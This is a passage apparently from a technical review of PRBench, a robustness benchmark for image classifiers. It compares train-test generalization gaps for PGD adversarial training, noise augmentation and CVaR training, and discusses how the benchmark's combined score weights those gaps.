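PRBench offers only indirect evidence about small training sets, from the gap between scores on training and test images. At the training radius, the average share of perturbations classified correctly is higher on training images by 11.4 points for PGD training, 4.8 for added noise and 3.9 for CVaR training. These gaps must refer to all images, because PGD training scores 99.6% on the test images it classifies correctly before perturbation, and adding 11.4 points would exceed 100%. The larger gap suggests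 that PGD training would lose more if data were scarce, but confirming this would require training on smaller sets.

Zhang and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the gap. The bound for adversarial training contains a term that is missing from the bound for CVaR training and does not shrink as the number of examples grows. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not show which method has the larger gap.

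A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. Under a PGD attack, the standard network has a gap of zero because it fails on nearly every image in both sets. PRBench's combined score still rewards small gaps, along with accuracy, robustness and speed, so its overall ranking depends partly on how heavily it weights the gap.
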